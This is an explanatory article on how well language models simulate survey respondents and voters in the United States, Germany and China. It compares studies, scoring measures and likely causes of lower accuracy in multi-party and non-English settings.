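# How accurately language models simulate public opinion in different countries: the advantage of English-speaking populations and two-party systems

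## How a language model stands in for survey respondents, and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and researchers can prompt one to answer survey questions as if it were a particular person. Its answers match those of real people better in some countries than in others. Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024), in *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate survey respondents in the United States, Germany and China. They got the closest match for Americans and concluded that simulation works best in "English-speaking, bipartisan, and democratic settings". In this literature, "bipartisan" means two-party.

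Germany differs from the United States in both language and party system, and China differs in both language and political regime, so comparing the three countries cannot show which of these differences affects accuracy. The question has some practical importance. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), people use simulated respondents to estimate opinion, do market research and test questionnaires, and the market-research association Esomar has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data.

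### From a survey record to a silicon sample

The method starts with an ordinary survey, such as the American National Election Studies (ANES), which record how people say they voted and store each respondent's answers as a row of codes. In *Out of One, Many*, the first study of this kind on American voters, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took up to ten items from each row: race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, churchgoing, whether the person talks politics with family and friends, feelings about the flag, and state of residence. They used a template to turn each code into a short first-person sentence, left out the sentence for any question the respondent had skipped, and called the resulting description the persona.

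The persona becomes a prompt once the researchers add a question and some instruction about how to answer it. Qi and colleagues address the model as "you", and so do von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *United in Diversity?*, a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections. Here is an invented prompt in that style:

> You live in Germany. You are a 46-year-old woman with vocational training and a full-time job. Your views are slightly left of center, and you feel close to the Greens. The parties in this federal election are CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens, FDP, Left and AfD. Which party do you vote for? Reply with the party's name only.

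The first sentence of the persona gives the country, and the third describes the respondent's attitudes. Attitudes differ greatly from age or schooling as inputs, since a persona that names a party already reveals much of the answer. In their review of the methods, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) point out that including attitudes changes the task if the intended use starts from demographic facts alone.

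Researchers get survey answers from a model in several ways. For their vote study, Argyle and colleagues ended each persona with the words "In 2016, I voted for" (or the year in question) and looked up the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and similar words, did the same for the corresponding Clinton words, ignored all other words, and rescaled the two sums to total 1. A Republican total above 0.5 counted as a Republican vote. Other researchers let the model write but restrict it to the listed options, ask it for a probability for every option, or take a free-form reply and have the same model sort it into a category. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran eight such procedures on ten models and four surveys, producing 32 million simulated answers, and found that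 the choice of procedure by itself changed how well the answers matched people's.

The last step is to combine the personas' answers into group totals, either by counting each persona's more likely answer or by averaging the probabilities. If each of a hundred personas has a 0.55 probability of voting Republican, counting gives a Republican share of 100%, while averaging gives 55%. Ahnert and colleagues average where their procedure yields probabilities and count where it yields a single answer. Von der Heyde and colleagues built personas from 26,047 respondents to the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Before adding up the answers by country, they applied survey weights, which are numbers that correct for groups the survey reached too rarely or too often.

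The full set of answers, one per persona, is the silicon sample. In symbols, the simulated share of party $v$ is

$$P(v)=\sum_b P(v\mid b)\,P(b)$$

where $b$ runs over the kinds of people in the survey. $P(b)$, how common each kind of person is, comes from the survey. $P(v\mid b)$, how that kind of person votes, comes from the model. Argyle and colleagues set it up this way because the people who write on the internet are no cross-section of the electorate, and drawing the personas from a representative survey repairs the mix. It does nothing for a model that is wrong about how a given kind of person votes.

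### Where the model's information comes from

A language model can stand in for survey respondents only because its training text contains a good deal of information about public opinion. People argue about politics on forums, journalists write up polls, and political scientists describe who votes for whom. A model will better predict what follows "I am a Republican. I voted for" if it has learned how party affiliation relates to voting. The training text may also include published survey data, in which case a good match for a past election is partly recall. Ahnert and colleagues therefore added the 2025 German election to their tests, because most of their models' training text predated it.

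Estimates of English's share of the web vary with the counting method. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, against 5.9% for German, 1.8% for Polish, 1.3% for Chinese and 0.4% for Slovak. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (OBDILCI, 2026), which accounts for sites in several languages, puts English at 22% of web pages among the million most visited sites. Neither figure measures training data, which developers select and filter before use. Google, Hugging Face and others build training datasets from Common Crawl's web archive. Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented in that archive, and since December 2024 it has been asking speakers of other languages to help correct this.

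Language is only a rough proxy for country. English text covers India and Nigeria as well as the United States, and people write about American elections in many languages. German is third on W3Techs' list, just behind Spanish, so Germany is a fairly mild test of how a shortage of text affects a simulation. If accuracy depended only on the amount of text in a country's language, simulations of Slovakia should be much less accurate than those of Germany. Even where text is plentiful, the people who write it may not resemble the people who vote, and von der Heyde and colleagues list this digital divide as a separate possible cause of inaccuracy.

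### Parties, and why their number matters

Two parties take nearly all the votes in a two-party system, such as that of the United States, while several parties win substantial shares in a multi-party system, such as Germany's. The difference is largely due to electoral rules. Where only the first-placed candidate in a district wins a seat, a vote for a small party usually achieves nothing. Proportional representation helps smaller parties survive by giving out seats roughly in line with vote shares, though in Germany a party generally needs at least 5% of the vote to qualify. Party identification is a lasting attachment to a party, which may differ from a person's vote in any one election. In the United States the two mostly coincide, but a German voter who identifies with the Christian Democrats may vote for the Free Democrats to help a likely coalition partner reach 5%. Choosing a party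 other than one's favourite because of the vote's probable effect is called strategic voting. Qi and colleagues suspect that it explains GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors in Germany, since ideology and party membership alone do not reveal this calculation, but they did not test the explanation separately.

The number of parties also matters because it changes what a score means. In the data that Ahnert and colleagues use, the 2016 American vote question has three possible answers (Clinton, Trump, did not vote) and the 2017 German one has nine.

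### Scoring each person's answer

The simplest measure is the agreement score, which Qi and colleagues use. It is the share of respondents whose simulated answer matches their real one.

The agreement score takes no account of luck. Cohen's kappa does:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the agreement score and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* computes $P_e$ by multiplying each party's share among the real respondents by its share among the simulated ones, then adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

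The table below uses an invented example in which a model gets 60 of 100 respondents right. In the first and third rows, the simulated party totals equal the real ones.

| Real votes | Agreement score | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties: 60, 40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Two parties: 60, 40; the model names the larger party every time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Six parties: 30, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.50 |

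For the first row, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.48. With two parties, 60 correct answers out of 100 is only slightly better than chance, and a model could get that many while ignoring the personas. A model that gets 60 right with six parties has picked up a lot about who votes for whom. In the six-party country, 33 correct answers would give the same kappa as 60 in the two-party country. So a lower agreement score for Germany than for the United States is, taken alone, weak evidence that the German simulation is less informative.

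Kappa depends on a definition of chance, which is a convention. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes other definitions, such as a fair coin, which would raise the first row from 0.17 to 0.20. A bigger problem arises when nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer. Among Black respondents in 2012, Argyle and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.97 but a kappa of 0.31. They regard kappa as unreliable in such cases and print the agreement score next to it. The two scores can also be seen as measuring different things, since the model was right about almost everyone but not very good at identifying the few who voted differently from the majority.

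Ahnert and colleagues use a third measure, the macro-averaged F1 score. For each party, it combines the share of simulated votes for that party that are correct with the share of the party's real voters that the model correctly assigns to it. It then averages the results across parties, giving small parties the same weight as large ones. A model that never predicts a vote for the Free Democrats can still have a decent agreement score, but the omission will lower its F1 score.

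No model should be expected to score 1 on any of these measures. A few ANES respondents describe themselves as strong Democrats but report voting for Trump, and nothing in a short persona would predict that. People also answer inconsistently. Hou and Wang cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which American adults who answered the same survey questions twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

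### Scoring the totals

The measures above all assess individual accuracy, which is how well the model predicts each person's answer. Aggregate accuracy is how well the simulated totals or averages match those of the population. For elections, the usual measure is vote-share error, which is the absolute difference between each party's simulated and actual vote shares, averaged over the $K$ parties.

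$$\text{vote-share error}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\text{simulated share}_k-\text{actual share}_k\right|$$

The number of parties distorts this measure as well, in the opposite direction. Suppose that the simulation puts 12% of the votes with the wrong party. With two parties, one comes out 12 points too high and the other 12 points too low, and the vote-share error is 12 points. With six parties the gaps still sum to 24 points, but dividing by six leaves an error of 4. Total variation distance, which Ahnert and colleagues report for groups of voters, avoids the problem because it is half the sum of the gaps, here 12 points in both countries. (For answers on a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they use Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the misplaced answers would have to move.)

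A simulation can get every party's total right and still get most individual votes wrong. If the 100 real votes in the earlier six-party example are assigned to the personas at random, every party's total is exactly right and the vote-share error is zero, but on average about 80 of the 100 personas have the wrong vote. Ahnert and colleagues use a similar shuffle as the baseline that a simulation should beat.

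Errors in groups can cancel in the same way. Hou and Wang give the example of two groups of equal size in which 30% and 70% of real people favour something, while the model gives 50% for both. The overall figure is correct at 50%, but the difference between the groups is lost. In another of their examples, the real figures are the same, the model gives 40% and 80%, and the silicon sample wrongly draws 70% of its personas from the first group and 30% from the second. The simulated total is 52%, close to the true 50%, because the faulty mix offsets most of the model's ten-point overestimate in each group. With the correct mix of personas, the total would be 60%.

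Of the 27 empirical studies that Hou and Wang include, 23 compare the overall distribution of simulated answers with the human one, and 6 check individual responses (some do both). Even if the distributions matched on every question, a simulated respondent could still combine answers in a way that no real person does. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes a separate measure for this, comparing whole sets of answers and using a second human sample as the standard.

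Running more personas does not fix any of these errors. Hou and Wang calculate that if the true share is 45% and the model's built-in share is 50%, a nominal 95% confidence interval from 100 simulated answers contains the true share 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the interval is narrower and contains the true share 10.9% of the time.

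## Vote choice, respondent by respondent: the United States and Germany

### GPT-3 and three American elections

Argyle and colleagues produced the American result that later studies use as a benchmark. They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, one persona for each ANES respondent in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and compared the model's choice between the two main candidates with the vote the respondent reported. They left out people who did not vote or who backed a third candidate. The 2020 personas lack two of the usual ten items, the flag question and the state of residence, because the data were not available at the time.

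| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Agreement score | Kappa | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each either-or vote reflects a position on a continuous scale from firmly Democratic to firmly Republican, and estimates how strongly real and simulated positions correlate. It is well above kappa on the same data. Argyle and colleagues report the correlations in their main text and the kappas in an appendix, so people who read only the main text see only the higher figures. Still, a kappa above 0.7 is a good result for a model not trained for the task.

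GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have included anyone's account of how they voted in 2020. GPT-3 still predicted individual votes most accurately for that election, but its estimate of the overall result was the furthest off, with Trump's share six points too high.

Argyle and colleagues took these results as evidence of "algorithmic fidelity", their term for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups. They set four conditions for it: readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones, readers can infer the persona's background from an answer, the answers follow naturally from the persona, and the links between variables match those in human data. The vote study is relevant to the last two conditions. To test the first two, they had GPT-3 list four words describing Democrats or Republicans,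 as people had done in an earlier survey, and hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human ones.

A third study tested the last condition more widely. GPT-3 predicted each of a set of ANES answers from a respondent's other answers, and Argyle and colleagues compared how strongly items were linked in the real and simulated data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was under 0.03. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reran this study on 500 of the 2016 respondents with many different set-ups. According to Ahnert and colleagues, the results varied widely between models and between ways of writing the input. Algorithmic fidelity is a claim about groups, and Argyle and colleagues write that it does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

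### How much of the American accuracy is party identification

The overall agreement scores average over large differences between kinds of voter. For people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, GPT-3 agreed with the reported vote 97% of the time in all three elections. For weak partisans, the figure was 74% in 2012 and 2016 and 82% in 2020. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was 59% in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, when the kappa was only 0.02. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, since they are the most torn between the parties and the least interested in politics. That is fair, but GPT-3 still did best where the persona's description already strongly indicated the vote.

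They also removed items from the 2016 personas, one or two at a time. GPT-3 could predict the vote from either party or ideology, though party was more useful. With both removed, the remaining eight items together still predicted the vote better than any one of them alone. In another comparison, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed almost as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. One likely reason is that the task is fairly easy once the persona names a party.

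In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) tested a much later OpenAI model without that help, on 2,882 respondents to the 2024 ANES. Their personas included facts such as race, education, household income and sexual orientation, but not party or ideology. GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0% of the votes correctly. They also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to the same facts, and it predicted 64.8% correctly. Naming Kamala Harris every time would have been right for 53.2% of respondents (1,532 of 2,882).

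A newer model beat the simplest possible guess by only eight points, even though it was simulating Americans in English with two serious candidates to choose from. Neither the language nor the party system guarantees high accuracy. The high American scores depend heavily on attitudinal information, and any comparison with another country needs to account for whether the same information predicts votes as well there.

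### GPT-3.5-Turbo on Americans and Germans

Qi and colleagues made that comparison with ANES and its German counterpart, the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES). They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine being a citizen of the respondent's country, gave it the respondent's race, gender, age, education, income, religion, ideology and party, and asked how it would vote. Agreement was higher overall for the American sample, at 0.958 for Democrats and 0.899 for Republicans.

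In Germany, agreement was above 0.80 for the centre-right CDU/CSU, the centre-left SPD and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), but much lower for the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP), the Greens and the Left. GPT-3.5-Turbo did nearly as well for some German parties as for the Republicans, which a single average for Germany does not show.

Qi and colleagues attribute the split to Germans voting strategically to influence the next coalition, whereas American voters mostly stick to their party. This explanation fits the FDP and the Greens, which have often been junior partners in government. It also fits the AfD, because the other parties refused to govern with it, so a vote for it could hardly be meant to shape a coalition. It fits the Left less well, because that party had never joined a federal government.

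Alternatively, many people who vote for small parties may have no lasting tie to them. Someone who votes for the FDP because they like it this year is not voting strategically, but a persona without a party label gives the model little information for predicting that vote. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing which voters the model got wrong. The agreement scores of Qi and colleagues do not show this, but a more detailed study of the 2017 German election examines it.

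### The 2017 German election

Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, tested whether the American findings hold in Germany. They built personas from 1,905 GLES respondents who were eligible to vote in 2017 and reported whether and how they voted. Each persona had 13 items, including age, education, income, religiosity, left-right position, party identification and its strength, residence in East or West Germany, and views on immigration and income inequality. They gave the prompts in German to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation.

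Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party. Von der Heyde and colleagues asked about the party vote, as does *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of voting advice from language models, because local circumstances may affect the candidate vote. Their question had nine possible outcomes, including not voting, spoiling the ballot and voting for a small party.

They drew five answers per persona at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that leaves the choice of words largely to chance, and searched the text for party names. Some of GPT-3.5's 9,525 answers were odd, including 16 that described respondents aged 58 to 94 as too old to vote.

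On average, 46% of the simulated votes matched the reported ones. GPT-3.5 predicted too many non-voters and too many votes for the Greens and the Left, and too few votes for the FDP, the AfD and the small parties. Its totals for the CDU/CSU and the SPD did not differ significantly from the reported ones.

Von der Heyde and colleagues then fitted a regression to the same 13 items, and it scored 0.62 against GPT-3.5's 0.46. Their appendix labels both figures F1 scores. They are not the macro-averaged F1 that Ahnert and colleagues use, however. Averaging the nine outcomes equally gives about 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.52 for the regression. The 0.46 equals the match rate, as an F1 score pooled over all respondents must when each one gets a single prediction, so it makes sense to read the 0.62 as roughly a match rate too. (The regression had an advantage: they fitted it to the very votes that it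 then had to predict.)

Differences in chance agreement explain little of the gap between the German and American results. If the simulated party shares had equalled the real ones, chance agreement in Germany would have been about 0.16, and the match rate of 0.46 would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.36. GPT-3's kappas for the United States were about twice that. But the studies also used different methods. Argyle and colleagues left out non-voters, who are hard to predict, and took the likelier of two candidates for each persona, while von der Heyde and colleagues sampled answers from the model.

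### Why party identification fails for some parties

To find out what the simulated votes depended on, von der Heyde and colleagues ran the same regression on the real votes and on GPT-3.5's. In both, identifying with the SPD, Greens, FDP, Left or AfD raised the chance of voting for that party. Most other associations differed. In the real data, people who identified with the Greens were especially unlikely to vote for the AfD, and people who identified with the AfD were especially unlikely to vote for the Greens. GPT-3.5's votes did not show this pattern. People who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote for the Greens in both sets of data, but more likely to vote for the AfD in the real data only.

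Party identification helps predict vote choice only for voters who identify with a party and vote for it. The next table shows the share of each party's voters who identified with that party, alongside the F1 scores. The shares are calculated from an appendix table that shows how each party's supporters voted.

| Party | Share of its voters who identify with it | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
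| CDU/CSU | 76% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SPD | 71% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 65% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Left | 59% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| AfD | 41% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| FDP | 38% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Small parties | 20% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

GPT-3.5's score falls almost in step with the share of a party's voters who identify with it. Von der Heyde and colleagues say that only half of AfD and FDP voters identified with their party, but their table shows a share closer to two fifths. The regression's scores also fall, so these voters are harder to predict whatever the method. But the regression's score falls less for the AfD than GPT-3.5's does, and the gap between the two is widest there, at 0.25. The personas contained usable information about AfD voters, such as their views on immigration, but GPT-3.5 used it poorly.

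The same data show that strategic voting is at best part of the explanation. About 27% of FDP voters identified with the CDU/CSU, the FDP's natural coalition partner, and some of them may well have been voting for a coalition, as Qi and colleagues suppose. Another 26% or so identified with no party. Among AfD voters, 29% identified with no party and 18% with the CDU/CSU. Coalition tactics can hardly account for these voters, since nobody expected the AfD to enter government. Loose party ties explain more of the cases than strategic voting does.

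GPT-3.5 also cannot have relied on party identification alone. Copying the party from each persona, and giving no answer for the 22% of respondents without one, would have matched about 55% of the reported votes, whereas GPT-3.5 matched 46%. Where its answers differed from the stated party, they lowered its accuracy overall.

Drawing votes at random may partly explain the low score. If a forecaster knew exactly how each party's supporters had split their votes, and drew each person's vote at random from that split, the party totals would be right, within sampling error, but only about 43% of individual votes would match. Always choosing the most likely party would match more individual votes but make the totals less accurate. A score of 46% from random draws is therefore not quite as bad as it looks next to the American score of 87%, which came from choosing the most likely vote each time.

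### Two opposite results for the AfD

The two German studies agree that GPT-3.5 simulated CDU/CSU and SPD voters fairly well and FDP voters badly, but they disagree about the other parties. Qi and colleagues place the AfD among the well-simulated parties, with agreement above 0.80, while von der Heyde and colleagues rank it last of the six main parties, with an F1 score of 0.33. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 simulated the Greens and the Left poorly. In von der Heyde and colleagues' study, it predicted votes for these two parties too often but identified their voters better than the AfD's.

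Part of this may come from scoring. Qi and colleagues say that they divide their results by partisanship, which could mean the party that people voted for or the party that they identify with. If it means the party they identify with, the AfD's high score is easy to understand. In the 2017 data, 77% of AfD identifiers voted for the party and 18% did not vote, so predicting that everyone votes for their own party is right for 94% of the AfD identifiers who voted. The many AfD voters without a tie to the party, on whom GPT-3.5 failed in the other study, would not count towards the AfD's score. Scoring cannot be the full explanation, because the same rule would be right for between 73% and 77% of the identifiers of each of the other five parties, and Qi and colleagues report a wide gap among those five.

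The prompts also differ. Qi and colleagues' printed template is in English, addresses the model as "you" and asks whom it will vote for, which assumes that it will vote. Von der Heyde and colleagues wrote their prompts in German and in the first person, included not voting as an option, and added information on immigration, inequality, region and strength of party identification. The studies also used different models, though both are called GPT-3.5. OpenAI tuned the Turbo version for conversation, and such tuning can change which parties a model names.

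The year of the election could matter most for the AfD, which was founded in 2013 and entered the federal parliament only in 2017. Its voters that year had little time to form a lasting attachment to the party, and a later survey might include more AfD voters whose personas identify them with it. Qi and colleagues do not state which German election their data cover, and the only year in their printed prompt is 2020, when Germany had no federal election. Nobody has varied these features one at a time with the original models, so the cause of the contradiction remains unknown. Neither study alone is a good basis for claims about which German parties language models misjudge.

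### Newer models on the same voters

Newer models have long since replaced all of the models behind these early results. OpenAI had planned to retire text-davinci-003 by January 2024, more than a year before von der Heyde and colleagues published their study in a journal in April 2025. Researchers have since returned to the same surveys with other models.

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the GPT-3.5 study. It used the 2017 GLES data again, with much the same items and in the original German wording, and asked GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama 3 models to predict respondents' votes. GPT-4o gave the AfD and the Left too many votes, whereas GPT-3.5 had given the AfD too few. GPT-4o also rarely predicted that anyone would stay at home, which GPT-3.5 had predicted too often. One of the small Llama models heavily over-predicted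 the Left. The election, the survey and the language were the same as before, so the direction of these errors must come from the model or from the way the researchers obtained the answers, not from Germany's party system.

Party identification again mattered a great deal. Holtdirk and colleagues shuffled each item in turn among the respondents and measured how much accuracy a regression lost. Shuffling party identification lowered accuracy by 0.31, around four times as much as shuffling age, the next most important item. When they removed party identification, every method got worse, but language models not trained on survey answers worsened most and over-predicted the AfD and the Left more strongly.

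They also take the large errors in the party totals as evidence that the model was not merely recalling the 2017 result. That result is all over the internet, so a model that reproduced it would have got the totals about right. However, a model could still have picked up facts about individual groups of voters from published analyses.

Of the studies covered here, only Ahnert and colleagues tested the same newer models on both countries. They used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and surveys that included the 2016 ANES, the 2017 GLES and the 2025 GLES. The method of getting an answer from the model affected the German scores more than the American one. Restricting the model to a list of valid answers, instead of using the probabilities of the first word, raised the F1 score by an average of 0.15 for the United States, 0.24 for Germany in 2017 and 0.22 for Germany in 2025. Part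 of a gap between the countries can therefore come from a procedure that happens to suit the American question. On some of the surveys, their best set-ups scored close to a statistical model trained on real answers, which they treat as the highest score a persona can be expected to reach.

*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond the vote to an open question about the most important problem facing Germany. The researchers gave each model six facts about a respondent, including the party that he or she leaned towards, sorted the models' answers into 16 topics and compared the mix of topics with the real one. Llama 2 and Mixtral came reasonably close, but Gemma did not, and 42% of its answers for November 2019 were about COVID-19, which had yet to break out. Over ten rounds of the survey up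 to late 2021, Llama 2 matched supporters of the Greens and the Left best and those of the AfD worst. That agrees with the 2017 study of GPT-3.5, although the question was different. Party was again the most influential item in the persona.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, studied the internal signals of 14 open models rather than their answers. They first used the parties' own statements from an online voting guide to find the signals associated with each German party. They then gave the models personas with age, education, income, region and ideology, but no party identification, and measured how strongly each persona activated each party's signal. Compared with the 2021 GLES, the signals differed too little between kinds of voters. Rewording a persona without changing its meaning also altered some models' predictions.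 The study measured internal signals rather than votes, and the models were fairly small (3 to 8 billion parameters), but the finding is consistent with the other evidence that simulated Germans become more alike when their personas leave out party identification.

### Language and party system change together

The studies leave little doubt that early models predicted American votes better than German ones. Dividing the gap between its possible causes is another matter. Write the gap in accuracy as

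$$A_{\text{US}}-A_{\text{Germany}}=L+P+O$$

where $L$ is the effect of language, $P$ that of the party system and $O$ that of everything else that differs between the two countries or the two surveys. One measured gap cannot determine three unknowns. If the gap is 30 points, language could account for all of it, or for none. More respondents or more elections from the same two countries would measure the left-hand side more precisely without dividing up the right. Von der Heyde and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that they tested whether the American findings carry over, and not why they might fail to. Ahnert and colleagues likewise note that they could not examine language and political context independently.

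There are good arguments that both the training data and the party system matter. German text is in short supply, and von der Heyde and colleagues point out that a model may also project better-documented American conflicts onto German voters. In Germany's multi-party system, positions on different issues do not divide into two camps. The two causes may also work together. The researchers argue that online debate tends to reduce complicated politics to two sides, so a model may learn too little about a multi-party contest however much German text it is trained on.

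The regressions give a partial answer because they use coded survey answers and involve no language. Even with 13 items and fitting to the real votes, the German regression reached only 0.62, or a kappa of about 0.55. GPT-3 did better than that on Americans without any fitting. German votes in 2017 were therefore harder to predict from this kind of information, for reasons unrelated to a model's training text. The obvious possible reasons are the number of options and the weaker party ties.

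A shortage of German text could explain the remaining 16-point gap between GPT-3.5 and the regression, but so could the random draws, the regression's advantage of having been fitted to the answers, or a failure to learn how German parties differ. Difficulty in reading German is an unlikely cause, at least for later models. Small Llama models that Holtdirk and colleagues trained on real GLES answers predicted votes from German personas about as well as standard statistical methods did, so they could use the German wording once they had examples of who votes for whom.

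A result from the Czech Republic also counts against a simple rule that less text means less accuracy. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to simulate the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from survey respondents' social profiles. Although Czech has far fewer speakers than German and the ballot offered several serious parties and coalitions, the GPT-4o models' average error in vote shares was within the range of late polls by Czech agencies. This does not contradict the poor individual scores from Germany, because it measures total vote shares rather than individual votes, and the election took place before the models' training ended.

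A better test would change either the language or the party system, but not both. New Zealand elects its parliament under rules much like Germany's, and most of its people speak English, so simulating its voters would keep the language of the American studies but change the party system. The opposite case, a non-English-speaking country with a strict two-party system, is hard to find. It would be easier to prompt a model with the same German personas in both German and English, which von der Heyde and colleagues left to future research. That would test only the effect of the prompt's language, because a model answering in English may still draw on what it learned from German text.

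## Political attitudes in the United States and China

Party is a strong predictor of how a person votes, but a weaker predictor of what they think about climate change. In addition to simulating votes, Qi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions about policy and values as American and Chinese respondents. They base their claim that simulation works better for democracies than for authoritarian regimes on this half of the study.

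### GPT-3.5-Turbo on ten topics

Qi and colleagues took five American topics from ANES: immigration, gun control, abortion, climate change, and whether businesses must serve same-sex couples. They took five Chinese topics from Zuobiao, an online political questionnaire: political institutions, individual freedom, free-market principles, traditionalism, and nationalism. They measured accuracy with the same agreement score they had used for votes. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less accurate on opinions than on votes, and less accurate on Chinese opinions than on American ones. They describe the Chinese results as close to random guessing.

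They write that the models simulated opinions less accurately than votes in every country and regime, but only their American data allow a direct comparison. They simulated no German opinions, and they simulated no Chinese votes because China holds no competitive national elections. They also list the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey, as a source but report no results from it, so all their conclusions about authoritarian regimes come from Zuobiao.

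The study attributes the poor Chinese scores to the dominance of English in the training text and to the Western, English-speaking background of most of the model's developers. Neither factor is a feature of China's political system, although the study reports the difference as one between a democracy and an authoritarian state.

### Who answered the Zuobiao survey

Graduate students and researchers at Peking University set up the Zuobiao website, also known as the Chinese Political Compass, in 2007. Visitors rate 50 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Pan and Xu (2018), in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, analysed the 460,532 sets of answers that the site collected from 2012 to 2014. The survey is valuable because it covers subjects that officially approved surveys usually leave out. One statement, for example, is that Western multiparty systems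 are unsuitable for China in its current state.

Respondents to this survey were self-selected. Word of the site spread through student bulletin boards, and anyone could take part. Most of the respondents were young men, 21% were in Beijing, and about 10% were outside mainland China. The site kept only complete sets of answers, so the data exclude anyone who declined to answer even one statement. It also recorded little about the respondents beyond gender, year of birth, education, income and location.

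Pan and Xu corrected for the imbalance by drawing a new sample of 10,000 that matched China's urban population by province, age and gender. They then checked their main findings on who holds which views against the Asian Barometer, a nationally representative survey. Simulations based on the raw data lack this correction. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 2,000 respondents picked at random from the full Zuobiao dataset. Of these, 1,662 (83%) had a college degree, a far higher share than in the Chinese population.

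An agreement score from an unbalanced sample can still be correct, but it applies only to people like those sampled. A result from Zuobiao applies to Chinese people like those who took a political quiz in the early 2010s.

### One democracy and one authoritarian state

The 2024 study does not print its opinion questions, but the later study prints its own and uses the same two surveys and the same five American topics. Its questions therefore show how much the American and Chinese tests can differ in ways other than the countries' regimes.

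| | American test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,457 from ANES | 2,000 from Zuobiao |
| Year of the answers | 2020 | 2012–2014 |
| Persona | Race, gender, age, education, income, religion, ideology, party | Gender, age, education, income |
| Answer options | Three, or two for same-sex couples | Four |
| Expected score from picking options at random | 37% | 25% |

The last row follows from the number of answer options. A model that picked at random would score 12 points higher on the American questions than on the Chinese ones. On the Chinese scale, an answer of "agree" is also a complete miss if the respondent chose "strongly agree". If the 2024 study used similar options, part of the gap it found between the countries comes from the questionnaires.

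The difference in personas probably matters more. Qi, Huang and colleagues told the models each American's ideology and party, but Zuobiao records neither for Chinese respondents. The researchers say they left out race and religion because these vary less in China, which is reasonable, but the lack of ideology and party is still a serious handicap. The vote studies showed that simulations of Americans also get much worse without this information. A fair comparison would limit the American personas to gender, age, education and income.

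The questions differ in kind as well. Americans have heard politicians argue about abortion and guns for decades. The Chinese statements in the 2025 study are that rich people deserve better medical care, that the state has a duty to give foreign aid, that children's basic education should consist of traditional classics, that popularity is the basic standard for judging art, and that the state should set the minimum wage. The team labels the art statement "individualism". None of the five is about the political system, so this newer study cannot show whether models are especially bad at simulating what Chinese people think of authoritarian rule. (The 2024 study did include political institutions.)

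The regime could still plausibly affect how accurately models simulate public opinion. Pan and Xu measured how well a respondent's position on a single underlying scale predicts whether they agree with each statement. It predicted 69% of the Chinese answers, compared with 61% for a method that used only the average answer to each statement. Similar analyses of American surveys reach 79%. American voters learn which views go together from competing parties that take positions on many issues at once, and China has no such parties. If Chinese citizens' opinions are less tightly linked, any method that predicts one opinion from other facts about a person will do worse there, whatever language it was trained in. An authoritarian government also restricts what people write online, which limits what a model can learn about them.

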